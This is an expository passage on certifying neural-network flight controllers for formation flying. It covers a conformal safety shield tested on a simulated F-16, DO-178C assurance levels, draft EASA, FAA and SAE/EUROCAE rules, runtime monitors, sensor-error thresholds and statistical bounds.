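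### Monitors on the F-16, simulated and real

A filter can also enforce a requirement written in signal temporal logic. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, built such a filter for a network that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The network had to bring the aircraft to a commanded airspeed and keep it within a narrow band around that speed for the last few seconds of the run.

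Beirami and Islam's filter, which they call a shield, predicts the next airspeed with a simple formula and allows for errors using *conformal prediction*. They compared the formula's predictions with recorded runs and found the size of error that 70% of the predictions stayed within. The shield adds this error on both sides of each new prediction, looks six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, and picks a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case specification margin positive if it can. They compared it with a simpler "rule-based" shield that only limited how fast the throttle could change.

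Each controller flew 20 runs at each of four difficulty levels. The harder levels had noisier sensors, longer delays and a narrower speed band, and the hardest also changed the aerodynamics and the commanded speed. The table gives the share of runs that met the requirement.

| Conditions | Allowed speed error | No shield | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
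| Mild | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2% | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest case, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, the rule-based shield in 15, and the unshielded network in 12. The conformal shield's improvement over the unshielded network is probably real, but the four-run difference between the two shields could easily be chance. The conformal shield also made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change in commanded speed under nominal conditions, the network settled in 6.3 seconds with the conformal shield and 2.3 seconds with no shield.

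The mathematics supports a much weaker claim than the strong probabilistic safety guarantee Beirami and Islam describe. The 70% applies to one prediction at a time. If the errors were independent, six predictions in a row would all stay within their limits only about 12% of the time. The calibration runs used nominal conditions, so even the 70% may not hold under stress. The simulation held all of the aircraft's state fixed except airspeed and engine power. Keeping a set speed is also much easier than keeping clear of another aircraft that can turn.

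A monitor of some kind has since flown on the real aircraft. In April 2026, alongside the infrared intercepts of HAVE HEAT, the X-62A took part in a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to Kohler, the programme tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within operating limits set by their users. It also put an outside developer's AI agent on the aircraft. Such rules matter more when the people responsible for the flight did not train the agent. Kohler doesn't explain how the rules work, whether they covered separation from other aircraft, or how often they intervened.

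## What certification asks for, and what this evidence can supply

The X-62A is a research aircraft with safety pilots on board, so the people who approve its flights can accept a network that nobody fully understands. An aircraft for regular service has to pass *certification*, in which an authority examines evidence that the design is safe. The existing rules were written for software that people write line by line, and a learned controller fits them badly at almost every step.

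### The usual route to approval

Engineers first list the ways each function could fail and grade the worst effect of each failure. The grade sets the *design assurance level* (DAL), which determines how rigorously the developer has to work. For software, the details are in DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a standard that US and European authorities accept.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
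|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a mid-air collision | 71 | every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | no structural measure |
| E | None | 0 | nothing |

The levels let authorities assess software without counting safe flights. Nobody can fly the billions of rejoins needed to demonstrate a catastrophic failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, and developers of ordinary software don't try. Unlike wear in a bearing, a programming mistake is there from the first flight and causes the same failure whenever the right conditions come up. Authorities therefore ask how carefully the developer avoided and looked for mistakes, and they ask for more care where the harm would be greater.

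Much of that care goes into *traceability*. A requirement such as "keep 150 feet from the lead" is broken down into more detailed ones, such as "brake when the closing speed exceeds the safe limit", which a few lines of code then implement. A reviewer can follow the chain in both directions, and will notice unimplemented requirements and any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose a monitor contains the rule "if the separation is below 500 feet and the closing speed is above 10 feet per second, brake". At level C, one test in which it brakes is enough. Level B also needs a test in which it doesn't. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true and one with each of them false. If the program has a branch for missing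 position reports and no test reaches it, coverage stays below 100% and the engineer can see that the branch is untested.

### Where a neural network doesn't fit

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how each of these steps is hard to apply to a learned function in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, so they know the process from the applicant's side.

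The first difficulty is the requirements, because the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements. A safety specification supplies the top-level requirement, and "the separation is always at least 150 feet" is as clear as any requirement in conventional software. The lower-level requirements are harder to write, because they must constrain individual commands in a way that guarantees the separation. The network that always braked within 300 feet met its requirement at every step and still broke the separation limit.

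Requirements cannot be traced to the weights at all. The rejoin network has about 70,000 weights, and no reviewer can tell which ones serve the separation requirement, which serve the rejoin, or which serve no requirement.

Coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result is uninformative. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can give 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. The program that runs the rejoin network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. One observation puts 512 sums through that last step. Unless they all have the same sign, the program takes both branches, which meets even the level A requirement because the decision has only one condition. A network with random weights would also reach 100%, even if it flew the aircraft into the lead.

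Developers train the network on powerful machines, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, then convert it to run on the flight computer's small embedded processor. The conversion can change the network's output slightly, which can be enough to switch one of the sixteen commands to another.

### The rules in December 2026

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a standard to fill these gaps since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only networks that learn by supervised learning (from examples labelled with the right answer) and stop learning before they enter service. A developer can't use it if the safety assessment calls for anything stricter than DAL C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue.

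Even the first issue of the standard is late. The committee had about 1,800 comments to work through after its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a "gap analysis" for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. That report will only identify what the standard lacks, so usable rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning are presumably further off.

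The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published general guidance before approving much. Its concept paper of March 2024 is not binding, but EASA was already applying its concept papers to real projects in 2023, through special conditions. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only learned parts below levels A and B, citing limited experience and the fact that methods for the most critical levels don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA has left reinforcement learning to a later update of the paper.

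EASA (2026) released a draft of that update, Proposed Issue 03, in June. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still calls the document a proposal.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a repost of the agency's notice, lists a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, includes the regulations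 on initial airworthiness and uncrewed aircraft among those to be changed.

Neither proposal had become law by September. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that the second was still to come. EASA may give firmer dates soon, since it expects a fully revised European safety plan, which includes its rulemaking schedule, towards the end of 2026.

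The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, favours small steps, beginning with functions whose failure would do little harm. It separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. It also suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Where existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence needed in an *issue paper*, a document written for one project.

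The leading example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose the function because the stakes are low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the assurance level is only D. The company described the network, the conditions it is meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules.

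This shows that a neural network can pass the existing process, but a wingman would be much harder to certify. A poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. Collins could presumably also check the network against the algorithm it replaced, which gives a correct answer for every input, but no such reference exists for the rejoin.

### A wingman outside the draft standard

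A mid-air collision with a crewed lead aircraft is catastrophic, so a controller that could cause one belongs at level A. The draft standard excludes this controller for two reasons, either of which would be enough. Level A is two levels above the standard's maximum, and the standard does not allow the controller's training method.

The training condition looks the easier of the two to get round. A developer could record the trained controller's commands in millions of situations and train a second network to copy them. Learning from these labelled examples would be supervised learning, which is how other researchers made the ACAS Xu networks from a lookup table. But the labels would only record what the first network did, so an authority would still ask why those commands were safe. The copy would also still belong at level A.

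Severity depends more on the operation than on the network. If both aircraft are uncrewed and fly over an empty range, a collision may hurt nobody, and the assessed level could be lower. But most interest in learned wingmen involves a crewed lead, and in that case the level does not change.

Autonomy also complicates certification. EASA's 2024 paper covers systems that assist a person and systems that act under the full oversight of a person who can override them. A wingman with a safety pilot on board might count as the second kind. An uncrewed one, supervised remotely or not at all, would fall under advanced automation, which only the 2026 draft addresses. A human supervisor must also be able to do the job. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If a wingman is overtaking at 50 feet per second,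 its supervisor has seven seconds, minus the radio link delay, to notice, decide and act.

The draft standard also leaves out information security, which matters here because spoofing is the most plausible source of a persistent 70-foot position error. EUROCAE lists a separate assessment of security concerns, also due at the end of 2026. A developer may therefore have to address accidental sensor errors under one document and deliberate ones under another, even when both have the same effect on the flight.

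### Military rules

Most formation flying is military, and armed forces or defence ministries, rather than civil authorities, normally certify military aircraft. They often borrow from civil standards. In the United States, the handbook MIL-HDBK-516 lists the airworthiness criteria, and MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, sets out how to grade the risks. Unlike the civil draft, MIL-STD-882E has no restriction to supervised learning.

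MIL-STD-882E grades software by the severity of the possible accident and how much control the software has. Software in sole control of a catastrophic hazard gets the most demanding grade, 1, which calls for analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. The grade remains 1 even if an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. It falls to 2 when something else has to complete each command and redundant, independent protections cover every hazardous condition. Grade 2 does not call for analysis of the code. A learned wingman would face the same obstacle as in civil certification, because analysing its code reveals little about its weights.

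The important difference is that a military official of sufficient rank can accept the remaining risk, so flights like those of the X-62A can happen long before any general standard exists. But the official needs to know roughly how large the risk is, and that takes the same evidence a civil authority would want.

Work on learning assurance for military products seems to be at an early stage. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites a 2025 overview of initiatives that might suit such products.

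### Can a certified monitor carry the safety function?

If the network can't reach level A, perhaps a conventional monitor can, leaving the network to fly the rejoin at a lower level. Under ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent parts, one part can be at level A and the other as low as level C. With the monitor at A, the network could be at C, the highest level the draft standard allows, but the draft would still exclude it because it was trained by reinforcement learning.

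The old methods also work well on the monitor. The barrier filter for a tail chase is a short formula, so a reviewer can trace each term to the separation requirement, and a coverage figure for the code around it is informative. The filter's guarantee holds whatever the network commands, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the monitor's proof. ASTM International, another standards body, already publishes a practice, F3269, for bounding complex functions in this way.

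EASA rules out part of this approach in its paper, which states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A *constituent* is the network plus the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a learned part can't be given a lower assurance level for being a small piece of a larger system. The FAA took the same position with Collins, whose network did not get less stringent requirements for being a sub-component.

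Whether the rule applies depends on where the monitor is. A filter that adjusts the network's command looks very much like output processing, which would put it inside the constituent, where the rule plainly applies. A separate monitor with its own computer and sensors is outside the constituent, and the rule doesn't obviously forbid assigning the whole constituent a lower level because of that monitor. A developer would need EASA to agree with that reading before basing a design on it.

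The 2026 draft may relax the rule. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes a one-level reduction for systems shown to make flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help a wingman that could hit a crewed lead.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. In Have Leash, the network and the filter share one signal for the lead's position, so they don't count as independent against errors in that signal, which are the errors that matter most. A second sensor would fix this, but it would also need certifying at a high level, as would the backup controller if the monitor relies on one.

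A monitor also protects only against the hazards in its formula. The Have Leash filter, for example, does not account for the lead's wake. If the network can fly the wingman into that wake, the network still performs part of the safety function, and its assurance level has to reflect that.

The case for the monitor is still stronger than the case for certifying the network directly. Engineers know how to build a level A monitor, and EASA accepts that nobody may be able to open the "AI black box" completely and that the remaining risk may need to be handled by other means. But the argument works only for an aircraft with independent sensors and a backup that is safe from any state in which the monitor hands over control. On such an aircraft, safe separation hardly depends on the network.

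### What the robustness objectives leave open

EASA replaces traceability with *learning assurance*, planned actions that give confidence the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA says the learned part must have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", and that a main challenge is showing that models are "robust in all foreseeable conditions".

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) sets out what the objectives require in practice: numerical bounds on how well the network generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that it behaves stably and robustly across its whole *operational design domain*, the declared set of conditions for which the developer built the network. For a rejoin, that domain would include the starting positions and speeds, the lead's permitted manoeuvres and the expected sensor errors.

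*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting these objectives, so a developer who wants to use falsification or a noise threshold has to justify that choice.

The FAA may be easier to persuade. It worries that the draft standard looks too much at the development process and too little at the finished product, and it has described six characteristics that a trained model's requirements should cover. Every method discussed here examines the finished network and doesn't depend on how it learned, so the six fit fairly well:

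| FAA characteristic | What could support it for a rejoin |
|---|---|
| Precision (agreement with the expected output) | little, since no one knows the single correct command |
| Behaviour, intended and unintended | falsification, closed-loop proof |
| Expected error | random simulated flights |
| Level of confidence | statistical bound |
| Sensitivity to changes in the input | noise threshold |
| Completeness of the data | record of the starting states and lead manoeuvres used |

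The sixteen-command network jumps from one command to another, so measuring its sensitivity as the ratio of output change to input change gives either zero or a useless number. The noise threshold avoids this problem.

### What a counterexample is good for

If the requirement is that no flight within the declared conditions breaks the 150-foot limit, one counterexample confirmed by replay shows that the controller doesn't meet it. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", although a qualified model may carry a list of open problem reports. An authority seems very unlikely to accept a known failure that could lead to a mid-air collision as an open problem.

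In ordinary software, the developer could correct the faulty line, rerun the affected tests and keep the rest of the evidence. A neural network has no single line to correct, and retraining it produces a different network that may fail somewhere else, so the developer has to gather most of the evidence again.

Shrinking the operational design domain is often easier. A developer could restrict rejoins to starts near the lead's tail, where the network was most robust, and use a conventional check to refuse any other start. The colliding flight would then lie outside the declared conditions. This is legitimate as long as the check works and the remaining domain is useful, but it also makes it easy to exclude a failure without fixing it. An authority should ask what happens when a wingman drifts out of the permitted region halfway through a rejoin.

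A search that finds no failures can at least show that the developer looked for them in abnormal and edge-case conditions, which EASA suggests authorities should ask about.

### A noise threshold against a sensor's specification

A threshold becomes useful to a certifier when an engineer compares it with the sensor's stated accuracy. Manufacturers often state accuracy as a distance that the error stays within 95% of the time. In the remaining 5%, the error may exceed 71.55 feet, and a guarantee that no error below 71.55 feet can cause a collision does not cover larger errors.

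Suppose the wingman reads the lead's position once a second for a minute. Each reading has two coordinates, so there are 120 chances for an error to reach the threshold. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that at least one does so is:

| Accuracy (95% of errors) | Chance of reaching 71.55 feet in one rejoin |
|---|---|
| 20 feet | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 30 feet | 1 in 2,800 |
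| 40 feet | 1 in 19 |

On paper, all three sensors are well within the threshold. At one rejoin per flight hour, the first would meet the usual limit for catastrophic failures, but the second would exceed even the looser limit for major failures by a factor of about 35. Showing that a sensor is accurate to 30 feet and the controller tolerates 71 is therefore a much weaker argument than it sounds.

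These figures are upper limits on the chance of a collision. Most of the collisions that Krish and colleagues found needed sustained errors, so the true risk with the 40-foot sensor could be far below 1 in 19, but the threshold alone doesn't prove it.

The first row has the opposite weakness. It depends on the bell curve being accurate seven standard deviations from the centre, where nobody has data. If a fault that produces 100-foot errors occurs once in a million flights, the bound rises to about one in a million, however good the sensor is otherwise. The bound also holds only for the starting points tested in the simulator, and it is worthless against a spoofer. For spoofing, the engineer has to show that some check detects any false position before it reaches the threshold.

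### Statistical bounds and proofs

Random testing can meet the requirement for a numerical generalisation bound, provided that the test flights were not used in training. A simulator can run the 300,000 failure-free flights needed for the "major" failure category, so statistical evidence is most convincing at levels C and D, where the draft standard already applies. It is insufficient at the levels a wingman requires.

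This evidence can't cover the whole domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that no finite set of tests can show correctness across a large input space, so statistical testing alone doesn't satisfy EASA's objectives.

Only a closed-loop proof covers the whole domain at once. Certification could accept one in principle, since DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers of ordinary software replace some tests with formal proofs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among the methods EASA is exploring. A proof that every flight from the declared starting states stays 150 feet clear, for every permitted lead manoeuvre and sensor error, would verify the separation requirement directly, without the need to trace that requirement to the weights.

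An authority would then have to check the verifier and use flight data to check that the equations match the aircraft. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if people rely on the output unchecked. By the same principle, a neural-network verifier would need qualification if the developer relied on its proofs, but perhaps not if it only supplied collisions that could be checked by replaying them.

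None of these results is a safety case by itself. The usual way to combine them is an *assurance argument*, which breaks a claim such as "the wingman won't hit the lead" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building such arguments, to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

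For the rejoin, one claim would be that sensor errors stay below a stated limit, supported by the maker's data and flight records. A second would be that no error within that limit causes a collision, which needs a proof over the whole domain. A third would be that the simulator represents the aircraft. At present, there is evidence for the second claim at 16 starting points and almost no evidence for the third.
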